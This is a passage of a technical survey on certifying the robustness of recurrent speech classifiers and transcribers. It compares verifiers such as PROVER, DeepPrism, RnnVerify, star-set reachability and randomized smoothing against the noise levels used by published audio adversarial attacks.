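Ryou and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing the lines for the square and logarithm with plain intervals. On a spoken-digit classifier, with single planes for the gates, the certified share fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. The network and the method for bounding its gates stayed the same, so most of the proofs at −80 dB depended on using lines to bound these signal-processing steps.

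### How much noise the verifiers can certify

The digit classifier uses the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, in which six speakers say the ten digits. The recordings have 8,000 samples per second and are split into frames of 256 samples, with a new frame starting every 200 samples. An average recording has 14.7 frames, or about 0.4 seconds. The network has an ordinary layer of 40 ReLU units followed by two LSTM layers of 32 units each, and it is 83.6% accurate.

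The larger classifier uses Google Speech Commands, a collection of single spoken words with 35 labels. It has 50 ReLU units and two LSTM layers of 50 units each, and is 80% accurate. Using mixtures of planes, PROVER certified 75% of the correctly classified recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB, which gives certified accuracies of about 60% and 37% over all recordings. On digits, PROVER could handle much louder noise. At −70 dB, the loudest level tested, mixtures certified twice as many recordings as single planes.

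Lin and colleagues later tested DeepPrism on the same two datasets. The table shows the shares of inputs that DeepPrism certified with single planes and with its finest mixtures, which divide each gate's rectangle into sixteen smaller ones.

| Noise level | Digits, single planes | Digits, mixtures | Speech Commands, single planes | Speech Commands, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 88% | 91% | 14% | 30% |
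| −85 dB | 84% | 89% | 8% | 23% |
| −80 dB | 72% | 85% | 3% | 6% |

DeepPrism's large advantage on images almost disappears on speech. With single planes at −80 dB, PROVER did about as well, certifying 70% of the digits and 3% of the commands. RNN-Guard certified none in either dataset. Using mixtures instead of single planes helped more than the choice between DeepPrism and PROVER, but mixtures were slow. On Speech Commands at −80 dB, the finest mixtures took over 11 minutes per recording, compared with 15 seconds for single planes.

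Mixtures did not always help, though. At −100 dB, DeepPrism certified 46% of the commands with single planes and 67% with sixteen rectangles, but only 31% when it divided each rectangle into two triangles. Every mixture includes the plane fitted to the whole rectangle, so gradient descent evidently failed to find good weights for some recordings. Since a proof by either method is valid, it makes sense to try single planes first and use mixtures, which take minutes longer, only for the recordings that single planes fail to certify.

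### Why Speech Commands is harder

Certifying a digit requires nine comparisons, one for each rival label, and certifying one of the 35 commands requires 34. Every comparison must succeed. If each succeeded 99% of the time and they were independent, all nine would succeed for 91% of recordings, but all 34 for only 71%. Real comparisons aren't independent, and some are much closer than others, such as "three" and "tree" in the Speech Commands vocabulary.

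More frames also make a proof harder, because error builds up from step to step, but the number of frames probably doesn't explain the gap between the two speech datasets. The Speech Commands classifier uses frames of 1,024 samples at 8,000 samples per second, so a one-second clip contains only about eight frames if they don't overlap. The running times also suggest that this classifier processes fewer frames than the digit network. DeepPrism's single-plane proofs took 15 seconds per command and 21 per digit, although the command network is wider and has more labels to compare.

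The length of the frames may matter more than their number. With four times as many samples, the worst possible noise in a Fourier value is about four times as large, because an attacker can choose the noise in each sample so that it all adds up. In an irregular sound such as "s", the Fourier value of the sound only about doubles, since its samples partly cancel. One-second clips of short words are also likely to contain near-silence, where the logarithm magnifies noise. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, which would require training classifiers on the same recordings with different numbers of labels and different frame lengths.

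### How faint is the certified noise?

Digital audio commonly stores each sample as a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. For a recording that uses this full range, a limit of −80 dB allows each sample to change by about 3 steps, −90 dB by about 1 step, and −100 dB by a third of a step. A certificate at −100 dB therefore doesn't cover any other 16-bit version of the same recording. It can only cover changes smaller than one step, such as small differences in how software resamples the sound. Even rounding the sound to 16 bits can cause a larger error, of up to half a step.

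Rounding also matters more at such low noise levels. Just below 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If a recording's peak is close to 1, a noise limit of −110 dB spans only about 50 of these gaps, and the Fourier transform then adds up a thousand rounded terms. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) notes that ignoring rounding has produced false certificates.

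Published attacks use much louder noise. The best-known is the attack on DeepSpeech mentioned earlier, which succeeded every time. The paper that describes it, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), measures distortion relative to the recording's peak, as PROVER's noise model does. The attack made DeepSpeech transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different wrong phrases, with an average distortion of −31 dB and a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. A refined version reduced the average to −38 dB, but it works reliably only if the system uses a simple method to turn the network's output into text.

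*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) uses the same measure for a single noise pattern that disrupts the transcription of many recordings. The pattern succeeded on 89% of unseen recordings at about −32 dB and on 56% at about −42 dB.

*Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the attack closest to PROVER's setting, because it targets a classifier trained on ten of the Speech Commands words. This classifier is convolutional, not recurrent, and has an accuracy of 89.2%. With noise at about −30 dB, which took 0.05 seconds to generate, the attack produced the attacker's chosen word in 97.8% of attempts.

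| Noise | Level relative to peak | Steps in a full-scale 16-bit recording |
|---|---|---|
| Certified for 67% of Speech Commands recordings | −100 dB | 0.3 |
| Certified for 85% of digit recordings | −80 dB | 3 |
| Carlini and Wagner, quiet end of the 95% interval | −45 dB | 184 |
| *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, 56% success | −42 dB | 260 |
| Carlini and Wagner, average | −31 dB | 920 |
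| Xie and colleagues, spoken commands | −30 dB | 1,040 |

Even the lowest amplitude in Carlini and Wagner's interval is 56 times that of the noise certified at −80 dB. Xie and colleagues used noise with over 300 times the amplitude certified at −80 dB and over 3,000 times the amplitude certified at −100 dB.

These ratios don't show how close the certificates come to the classifiers' real limits. Carlini and Wagner had to produce an entire phrase of their choosing, and found that each extra character required about 0.1 dB more distortion. To fool a single-word classifier, an attacker only has to make some other word score higher, which may take much fainter noise. Xie and colleagues did attack a word classifier, but they fixed the noise limit in advance instead of looking for the faintest noise that would work. The digit classifier presumably stops being robust for most recordings somewhere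 between −80 and −30 dB, but nobody has published attacks on it that would show where.

Papers on many newer attacks report a signal-to-noise ratio instead, which compares the total energy of the speech and the noise rather than their peaks. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) defines it as 20·log₁₀(‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂), where x is the speech and δ the noise. The two measures are easy to confuse. The paper cites Carlini and Wagner as reporting ratios between 30 and 40 dB, although their figures compare peaks.

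*TransferBreaker* (2026) describes an attack on transcription at a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB, where the noise has about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. The altered recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility. The noise resembles a steady hiss and may be faintly audible in pauses. Suppose that a recording's peak is five times its root-mean-square level, an average based on energy. Noise within the certificate's −80 dB limit then has a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 66 dB. The attack's noise has about 90 times the amplitude of the strongest noise the certificate could cover.

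Everyday noise is also far outside the certified range. Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. By that measure, this background noise is about 280 times the −80 dB limit. The classifiers may still work in quiet rooms, because ordinary noise isn't designed to mislead them and usually does much less harm than the worst case. Testing, unlike the existing proofs, can show how well they cope with it.

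### Changes that the noise model leaves out

Many harmless changes to a recording also fall outside the perturbation set. Delaying the sound by one sample, or 1/8,000 of a second, is inaudible. But for a pure 200 Hz tone, the delay changes some samples by almost 16% of the peak, nearly 1,600 times the −80 dB limit. An echo a tenth as strong as the original can change samples by a tenth of the peak, or 1,000 times the limit.

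Attackers can use such changes too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists an attack that adjusts the playback speed. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes attacks that put a short clip before the recording, which can cause errors in the transcript or suppress it entirely. The clip shifts the original samples later without altering them, so the noise model doesn't cover the result.

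*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) attacks a speech model by changing the features it extracts from a recording, not by adding noise to the waveform. A vocoder, a program that turns features back into sound, then generates new audio from the changed features. This audio sounds similar to the original, but its samples needn't be close to the original ones. A certificate based on sample-by-sample distance would therefore give little protection, even if it covered much louder noise.

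When a sound is played through the air, the loudspeaker and microphone alter the balance of frequencies, the room adds echoes, and there may be background noise. Carlini and Wagner assume that the altered file goes straight into the recogniser, but other attacks are designed to survive playback. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reports six examples that the recogniser always transcribed as the attacker's phrase. For each one, 25 people listened and tried to pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. In five of the six cases, only one or two of them succeeded.

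Attacks that still work when played aloud tend to be easier to hear. In listening tests for *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), people judged the more robust examples different from the clean recording 95% of the time. This fell to 71% when the attack also hid its noise under louder parts of the speech. A listener might notice some of these attacks, but a voice-controlled device often has to act when nobody is listening closely.

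Some of these changes may be easier to certify than noise. Making a recording louder by a factor a multiplies every Mel energy by a², which adds the same number, 2·log a, to every feature. A verifier would only have to check the network along a single line of inputs, instead of letting thousands of samples vary independently. A single echo with a known delay also has just one unknown, its strength, although the square and the logarithm turn the line of inputs into a curve. A real room has many echoes with unknown delays, which would add more unknowns. Still, a proof for a limited range of volumes or simple echoes would cover changes that happen in ordinary use.

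## How are long recordings handled in speaker recognition?

A speaker recognition system takes a voice sample and picks the speaker from a set of candidates. The samples vary in length and can run to hundreds of steps. The LSTM verifiers described so far work back through every step, so they become slower and less precise as recordings get longer. RnnVerify, the 2020 tool of Jacoby and colleagues, instead checks a network that performs only one step. It handles plain recurrent networks with ReLU units but not LSTMs, which were left for later work.

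### Replacing the memory with an input

RnnVerify cuts the link that carries a stored value from one step to the next and treats that value as an ordinary input, m. It adds another input, t, for the step number. The resulting feedforward network, which Jacoby and colleagues call the snapshot network, has one more neuron than the original, however long the sequence is. If m could take any value, almost any output would be possible, so the query also includes an invariant that limits m in terms of t.

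The earlier example, hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with inputs between −3 and 3, shows how this works. The question was whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. At the start of step t, the memory holds the output of step t − 1, so the invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1). RnnVerify passes two queries to Marabou, a verifier for feedforward networks:

- **Does the invariant survive a step?** At t = 1 the memory is zero, and so is the limit. If m ≤ 3(t − 1) at some later step, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is exactly the limit for the memory at step t + 1.
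- **Can the output reach 16?** With t between 1 and 5, m is at most 12, so the output is at most 12 + 3 = 15.

Marabou finds no counterexample to either, which proves the property for all five steps. For a longer sequence, only the upper limit on t changes.

Because the snapshot network has no record of individual steps, a query is limited in what it can express. In the basic method, the inputs must stay within the same range at every step. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the range can move linearly with time, for example between 4t and 5t at step t, and that more complicated patterns may need extra neurons. The features of a real voice change irregularly from frame to frame. Unless the query encodes that pattern, it needs one range wide enough for the whole recording, which is much wider than a small perturbation around each frame.

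### How the optimiser finds an invariant

RnnVerify uses only invariants that bound each memory unit between two multiples of t − 1. For a single unit, it can find the upper multiple, or slope, by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. In the example, a slope of 2 is too low because the memory could start a step at 2(t − 1) and end it at 2t + 1, above the new limit of 2t. A slope of 4 holds at every step but allows an output of 4 × 4 + 3 = 19, so it can't rule out 16. Any slope from 3 up to, but not including, 3.25 works.

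Units in the same layer complicate the search because each one's limit depends on the others. Take two units, adapted from an example in the paper, with x again between −3 and 3:

a becomes ReLU(a + b − x)

b becomes ReLU(b − a + x)

If b were always zero, a slope of 8 would be enough for a. But b can grow by 3 at each step, so b needs a slope of 3. The new value of a can then be as high as 8(t − 1) + 3(t − 1) + 3, which is 25 at the third step, above the limit of 24. Raising a's slope to 9 repairs the proof for three steps. For twenty steps, a needs a slope of 60, which loosens the limit at all the early steps.

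RnnVerify therefore chooses all the slopes in a layer together, using a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The program minimises the total gap between upper and lower slopes. It must include every time step, but it covers only one layer at a time, so solving it is much easier than unrolling the whole network. Marabou then checks the proposed invariant independently. If the invariant holds but is too weak to prove the property, RnnVerify reruns the optimiser to look for tighter slopes and repeats the check, up to a set number of rounds.

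When these attempts run out, the result is inconclusive. The property may be false, or Marabou's counterexample may start from a memory value that the real network never reaches. The second case arises easily, for example if we change the network to hₜ = ReLU(0.5·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ). The output can be 3 after one step, so the slope must be at least 3. With a slope of 3, the invariant allows a memory of 57 at step 20, and therefore an output of 31.5, although the true output never reaches 6. RnnVerify could prove that the output stays below 10 for five steps, but not for six. A constant limit, m ≤ 6, would prove this for any number of steps, because 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6, but it doesn't have the required form.

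### What the speaker-recognition study tested

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to distinguish 20 speakers from VCTK, a collection of recordings by many English speakers. Each network has about 220 neurons, very few of which have memory. The 40 inputs feed into one or two recurrent layers with two, four or eight memory units each, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 units and an output for each speaker.

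The test inputs were 25 random vectors of 40 numbers, not recordings, each repeated unchanged at every step. The perturbation could change every number by up to 0.01 at every step, a limit the paper calls arbitrary. With sequences of 2 to 20 steps, this gave 6 × 25 × 19 = 2,850 queries. At 25 milliseconds per step, the frame spacing of the spoken-digit classifier, 20 steps would be half a second of sound.

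Each query checked only whether the speaker with the second-highest score could overtake the winner at the last step. A proof therefore does not rule out that one of the other 18 speakers could do so, and full local robustness would require a separate proof for each of them. Since a random vector has no true speaker, the label treated as correct was the one the network gave before the perturbation.

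RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67%) and was inconclusive on the rest. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the average was 48.67 seconds, but the slowest query took 95 minutes. Marabou's checks of candidate invariants took 85% of the total time.

The share of queries that RnnVerify proved fell steeply as the number of memory units grew. It proved all 950 queries for the two networks with at most two memory units per layer. For the network with a single layer of eight, it proved all 25 queries at two steps, 5 at three steps and 2 at every length from four steps on. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline to the linear form of the invariants, since the limits keep rising with t while the stored values usually don't.

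RnnVerify's speed advantage is clearest on a seventh, smaller network, used to compare it with RNSVerify, an earlier tool that unrolls the network. On a query with 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. At 25 milliseconds per step, 180 steps would cover 4.5 seconds of sound, long enough for a spoken sentence, though the input again never changes.

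### Star sets

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, also avoid building an unrolled network, but they follow the set of possible hidden states from step to step. They describe this set as a star:

all points c + a₁·v₁ + … + aₖ·vₖ for which the numbers a₁, …, aₖ satisfy a list of linear inequalities

Here c is a centre and v₁, …, vₖ are fixed vectors. A zonotope has the same form, but a star's inequalities let it represent any bounded shape with flat sides and no dents.

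Stars suit neural networks because verification needs only simple operations on them. To apply a layer's weights, the verifier multiplies the centre and the vectors by the weight matrix and leaves the inequalities unchanged. To keep only the part of a star on one side of a plane, it adds one inequality. *NNV* (2020), which describes the verification tool that Tran and colleagues extended, notes that both operations are easier with stars than with the usual descriptions of polyhedra. A recurrent step must also combine every possible hidden state with every possible new input, which only requires joining the two lists of vectors and the two lists of inequalities.

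ReLU is the difficult part. In the example with inputs between −3 and 3, the first input is 3a₁, with a₁ between −1 and 1. ReLU leaves the positive half unchanged and turns the negative half into zero, so the exact result is two stars:

- h = 3a₁, where a₁ ≥ 0
- h = 0, where a₁ ≤ 0

The second step adds 3a₂ to both. Each result again extends to both sides of zero, so there are four stars, and after five steps there are 32. In the worst case, a layer with n memory units produces 2 to the power of n·T stars in T steps. The actual number depends heavily on the input. On the small network from the RNSVerify comparison, one of the 25 vectors led to a single star at 20 steps, which took 0.01 seconds. Another led to 3 stars at five steps, 34 at ten, 377 at fifteen and 4,181 at twenty, which took over six minutes. On average, though, the exact method was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20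 steps.

The approximate version keeps a single star. Where the input x of a ReLU can lie on both sides of zero, between l and u, it introduces a new variable y for the output and three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)

These describe the smallest triangle that contains the bent graph of ReLU. The triangle is loose near zero, like the straight upper line described earlier, but exact at both ends of the range. In the example with the factor 0.5, the upper limits are therefore exact (3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on). So the proof that the output stays below 10 succeeds at any length, whereas the linear invariant failed at six steps.

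Each step adds variables and inequalities, so the two linear programs needed to find the exact range of each ReLU input grow as the sequence goes on. Tran and colleagues can skip these programs for some or all units and estimate the range from the limits on each variable, which is much faster but gives wider triangles.

### Results on the same benchmark

Tran and colleagues ran their method and RnnVerify on the same six networks and 25 vectors. The table gives the number of vectors for which each proof succeeded at 20 steps, with the average time per query.

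| Memory units per recurrent layer | RnnVerify | Stars, ranges from linear programs | Stars, estimated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (5.0 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 23 (0.05 s) |
| 2 and 2 | 25 (8.3 s) | 9 (92 s) | 6 (0.3 s) |
| 4 | 12 (151 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| 4 and 2 | 15 (14 s) | 18 (14 s) | 15 (0.3 s) |
| 4 and 4 | 8 (2.6 s) | 21 (509 s) | 12 (0.4 s) |
| 8 | 2 (14 s) | 17 (11 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |

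Stars proved far more than RnnVerify on the four larger networks. Over all lengths, the rows of the paper's full results add up to 1,666 proofs out of 1,900 for stars with linear programs, against 968 for RnnVerify. The paper's text gives 1,241 for RnnVerify, which matches neither these rows nor the original study and understates the improvement. The paper also claims speed-ups of 100 to 5,000 times, but these depend on the network and the length. With two layers of four units and 20 steps, stars with linear programs took almost 200 times as long as RnnVerify.

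The first two rows are harder to interpret, because Tran and colleagues dispute some of RnnVerify's proofs. On the small network, RnnVerify classified all 25 vectors as safe at every length from 2 to 20 steps. The exact star method found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps.

The two papers may be checking different properties. RnnVerify's queries concern only the runner-up, while Tran and colleagues require the network to keep the same label. In one of their counterexamples, the network can switch from speaker 1 to speaker 10. This doesn't contradict RnnVerify's proof if speaker 10 was not the runner-up. RNSVerify's results support this explanation, because RNSVerify is a complete method and it agreed with RnnVerify on every query that both answered in the original comparison.

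But Tran and colleagues also raised the perturbation from 0.01 to 1, and RnnVerify still classified all 25 vectors as safe. Changes a hundred times as large would probably let the runner-up win at least once, so the tool may contain an error or one of the groups may have used it incorrectly. Jacoby and colleagues themselves traced a few irregular results to numerical instability in the optimiser or the verifier. Running the counterexamples through the network and noting which speaker wins would show whether they contradict the proofs. Until then, the 67% is best treated as provisional.

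### Sparse stars and hybrid zonotopes

The growing lists of vectors and inequalities also use a lot of memory. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presented a more compact version, the sparse star. It removes redundant vectors and stores the inequalities in a format that skips zeros, which saves space when most inequalities involve only a few of the variables. It can also discard variables according to their depth in the computation, which loosens the bounds.

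StarV extends the method to LSTMs and GRUs by enclosing each gate's product in a three-dimensional shape. The published test on these networks used handwritten digits and sequences of only two steps. The most cases were proved using sparse stars with linear programs, and the fewest by discarding variables and estimating the ranges. Stars can therefore be used on the kinds of network found in speech systems, but a test with two steps gives little evidence of how well they handle long recordings.

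Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, address the growing number of sets with hybrid zonotopes, which add variables that can only be −1 or 1. One such variable can switch between the two halves of a ReLU, so five can replace the 32 stars in the example. A solver may still have to work through many combinations of their values when it checks a property. A user can therefore limit the number of these variables, and the method then uses looser bounds for the remaining ReLUs. Zhang and Xu developed the method for networks whose output becomes their next input, as happens in control.

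### Invariants for networks that make decisions

Linear limits that keep rising forever are a poor fit for a hidden state that settles down. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) looks for regions that the hidden state never leaves. Its networks perform a task that neuroscientists give to people and animals. The subject watches dots that move randomly but drift left or right on average, then looks towards a target on that side.

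At each step, the network receives a noisy measurement of the drift and a signal that changes from 0 to 1 when it is time to answer. Its output should stay near 0 until then and move to 1 or −1 afterwards. It counts as having decided only if a set number of final outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most −0.5. A trial has 110 steps, but the first ten always have the same inputs, so the verifier can compute those steps in advance.

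One property requires the network to answer correctly whenever every measurement is above a given strength. Another requires that a single strong measurement in the wrong direction can't overturn all the others. A third depends only on the average strength. A counterexample to this third property would be as informative as a proof, because a network that answers wrongly despite strong evidence on average is not using all of that evidence. The check therefore tests whether the network adds up evidence over time, as classical theories say people do.

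Zhang and colleagues first compute the possible hidden states exactly, as a collection of polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides. When there are too many polytopes, they enclose them in larger ones. They then look for a polytope that one more step maps into itself. In the example with the factor 0.5, the possible values after successive steps run from 0 to 3, then to 4.5, then to 5.25. These ranges approach the range from 0 to 6. One step from anywhere in that range stays inside it, so it is an invariant for any number of steps. Unlike RnnVerify's separate limits on each unit, a polytope can also express relations between units, for instance that two units are never both large.

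If the enclosing region is too large to prove the property, the method refines it where the apparent counterexample arises. Zhang and colleagues report that this combination solved kinds of problems that were difficult for existing verifiers. It helps that their networks have few neurons and were trained to be easy to verify, and that there are long phases in which the same conditions apply to the input at every step. Speech has no such phases, so a similar invariant for a voice recording would have to hold for every frame that might come next.

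## What can be guaranteed for larger speech systems?

The verifiers described so far follow a network's arithmetic step by step, so every extra gate and time step adds computation and usually loosens the bounds. The largest speech network they have handled recognises only single words. For larger systems, including those that transcribe whole sentences, researchers have used randomized smoothing, which relies only on the network's outputs.

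### Voting over noisy copies

Smoothing adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample of a recording. It does this many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and outputs the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, treat this procedure as a new classifier g built from the original network f:

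g(x) = the label that f is most likely to give to x + noise

Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p, and p is more than one half. They prove that g then gives the same label to every recording whose distance from x is less than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

The distance here is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all samples. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9.

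The proof works because changing the recording only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap so much that a label common in one must be common in the other. In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is flat and at right angles to the shift, and the top label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − shift/σ). With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, a shift of 0.005 leaves a probability of at least 78%, and a shift of 0.01 leaves at least 61%. A shift of 0.0128 can lower it to 50%, and another label may then be equally likely. The radius is therefore 0.0128, the largest that can be proved from p alone.

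For one second of sound with 16,000 samples between −1 and 1, the smoothing certificate's radius of 0.0128 allows an evenly spread change of 0.0128/√16,000, or about 0.0001, per sample. That is −80 dB relative to full scale, the level at which a deterministic verifier certified 85% of spoken digits. The smoothing certificate also covers a change of almost 0.0128 to a single sample, which the deterministic one does not. But the radius does not grow with the length of the recording, so over ten seconds it allows only about 0.00003 per sample, or −90 dB.

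Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so it has to be estimated from a sample. The standard procedure, set out in *Robust and Accurate* (2022), uses a small batch of noisy copies to choose the label and a larger batch to count how often the network gives that label. A statistical test then converts the count into a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and a radius. Otherwise, it abstains.

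With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, roughly 9,100 must agree to establish that p is at least 0.9. Even if all 10,000 agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to 3.8σ.

### Which classifier has the guarantee?

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to an LSTM, a transformer or any other network. A recurrent network needs no unrolling and no planes to bound its gates. But *Position* (2025) makes explicit that smoothing turns the model into a different classifier, which decides by vote, and that the guarantee covers only this classifier. A device that runs the original network once on the clean recording gets no protection from the certificate.

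The device therefore has to run the network many times for each recording. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. Using fewer copies saves time but makes either false certificates or failures to certify robust inputs more likely.

The certificate is also probabilistic. With α = 0.001, up to one certificate in a thousand can be expected to use an overestimate of p. Rounding errors can also make certificates wrong, as they could for the deterministic verifiers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which the usual procedure issues wrong certificates, and proposes a corrected procedure.

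A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but louder noise makes the speech harder to recognise, which lowers p. Networks usually need training on noisy recordings before smoothing works well.

### From labels to sentences

Unlike a classifier, which chooses from a short list of labels, a transcriber can output any sentence. Olivier and Raj found that with noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts. When every transcript is different, a majority vote can't select one, and finding the most probable transcript would take thousands of runs.

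They vote on words instead. Take three transcripts of the same command:

- please turn the light on
- turn the light on
- please burn the light on

All three transcripts differ, so a vote on whole sentences is tied. Comparing the second word of each doesn't help either, because one transcript is missing "please", so its second word is "the". Once the transcripts are aligned, "turn" beats "burn" by two votes to one, "please" beats a gap, and the result is "please turn the light on".

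Olivier and Raj do this with ROVER, a 1997 program that combines the outputs of several recognisers. It uses the timing of each word to help align them. They used 16 noisy copies in most experiments because ROVER becomes impractically slow above about 50.

They also show how to certify a transcript using the word error rate, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to correct the transcript, divided by the length of the correct text. They fix a reference sentence s and a limit k, and sort every noisy transcript into one of two classes according to whether its error rate against s is below k. The theorem applies because this is ordinary classification. If the error rate is below k with probability at least p > 1/2, it remains more likely than not to be below k after any change to the input smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

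This guarantee is weaker than the one for labels. The reference is the system's own transcript, which may already be wrong. A 20% limit still allows one word in a ten-word sentence to change, and changing a word such as "not" could reverse the meaning. The guarantee also applies to single noisy runs and does not directly cover the word-by-word vote over 16 of them.

Olivier and Raj did not compute any of these certificates, because each would take tens of thousands of runs per sentence. Sixteen runs are far too few, since even if all 16 transcripts met the limit, the lower bound on p at α = 0.001 would be 0.65, which gives a radius of 0.0038 with σ = 0.01. Olivier and Raj suggest that *Center Smoothing* (2021) might give a tighter bound. That method picks the sampled output closest to most of the others and certifies how far that output can move. It is still unknown whether it would help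 with transcripts.

### How well the defended recognisers resisted attacks

The results for transcription therefore come from tests against particular attacks. Olivier and Raj tested two recognisers on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. One, DeepSpeech 2, combines convolutional and recurrent layers, and the other, from the Espresso toolkit, is a transformer.

Without an attack, DeepSpeech 2 has a word error rate of 9.7%. Adding noise with σ = 0.01 raises this to 27%, and voting alone lowers it only to 20%. After extra training on noisy speech, the rate with voting is 9%, so the defence does not increase errors on clean recordings at this noise level. At σ = 0.02 the rate is 12%. The transformer was not retrained. Instead, a filter reduces the noise in its input. With the filter and voting, its error rate is 8.1% at σ = 0.01, compared with 5.7% without the defence.

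The next table shows DeepSpeech 2's word error rates on 100 recordings under an attack that only tries to make the transcript wrong. The decibel figures are signal-to-noise ratios, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The attacker knows about the added noise and averages over 16 noisy runs when computing each step of the attack.

| Defence (σ = 0.01) | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB |
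|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on noisy speech | 12% | 50% | 64% | 82% | 100% |
| Trained on noisy speech, noise added in use | 11% | 30% | 46% | 57% | 82% |
| The same, with voting over 16 copies | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% |

Most of the protection comes from adding noise during both training and use. The vote mainly improves accuracy on clean recordings and makes almost no difference under attack.

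Olivier and Raj describe their strongest defence as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise. The table doesn't support this for attacks that only spoil the transcript. They estimate that noise is hard to hear at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 to 25 dB, but at 25 dB the defended recogniser still gets more than half the words wrong. The claim fits targeted attacks better. To make DeepSpeech 2 output a chosen sentence, the attack needed a ratio of 27 dB without a defence, 14 dB with σ = 0.01 and 8 dB with σ = 0.02. The noise therefore had to be about 4.5 and 9 times as strong as without a defence, which probably made it audible.

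Even with unlimited computing time, certificates for these recognisers would cover only noise much fainter than the attacks in the table use. For ten seconds of speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the certified radius with σ = 0.01 would be 0.032 if 10,000 noisy transcripts all met the limit. That radius corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 56 dB. The weakest attack in the table uses noise about 11 times as strong.

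Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, had already tested smoothing on the same two designs, with a single noisy copy and no vote. Their weakest attack changed each sample by at most 0.0001, the same limit as in the one-second example above. It raised the error rate of an undefended DeepSpeech 2 from 10.9% to 15.2%. With smoothing the rate was 25.4%, so the defence added more errors than the attack did. Smoothing began to help when the attack was ten times as strong, reducing the error rate from 46.4% to 32.3%.

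Another defence is a vocoder, which rebuilds the sound from its spectrum before it reaches the recogniser. Combined with noise training, it cut DeepSpeech 2's error rate under a targeted attack from about 100% to 37%, and the system never transcribed the attacker's chosen sentence. When the attacker could also compute the attack through the vocoder, the error rate rose back to 98%, though the system still did not transcribe the chosen sentence.

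### Noise on the waveform or on the features

A smoothing certificate covers changes to whatever the noise was added to. For audio, this can be the waveform or the features computed from it. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two choices give different guarantees. The paper uses a convolutional classifier, but the point applies equally to recurrent networks.

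The tests covered spoken commands with 12 labels and a collection of environmental sounds, using 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. For environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, the smoothed classifier was correct and had a certificate for 68.4% of recordings when noise was added to the features, and for 65.5% when it was added to the waveform. The certificates for feature noise give no definite guarantee about noise in the sound itself, because the logarithm magnifies noise in quiet stretches, so a fixed distance between features has no fixed equivalent in the waveform.

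Two waveform certificates with the same radius can cover different levels of noise relative to the recording. With σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.008 for both datasets. This is 3.2σ, the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 noisy copies of each recording, so the network must have given the same label to every copy of many recordings. But the certified noise was 84 dB below the speech and 91 dB below the environmental sounds. Park and colleagues attribute this gap to different waveform energies. Length alone would explain the 7 dB difference, because the environmental clips last five seconds instead of one and all recordings have the same average level.

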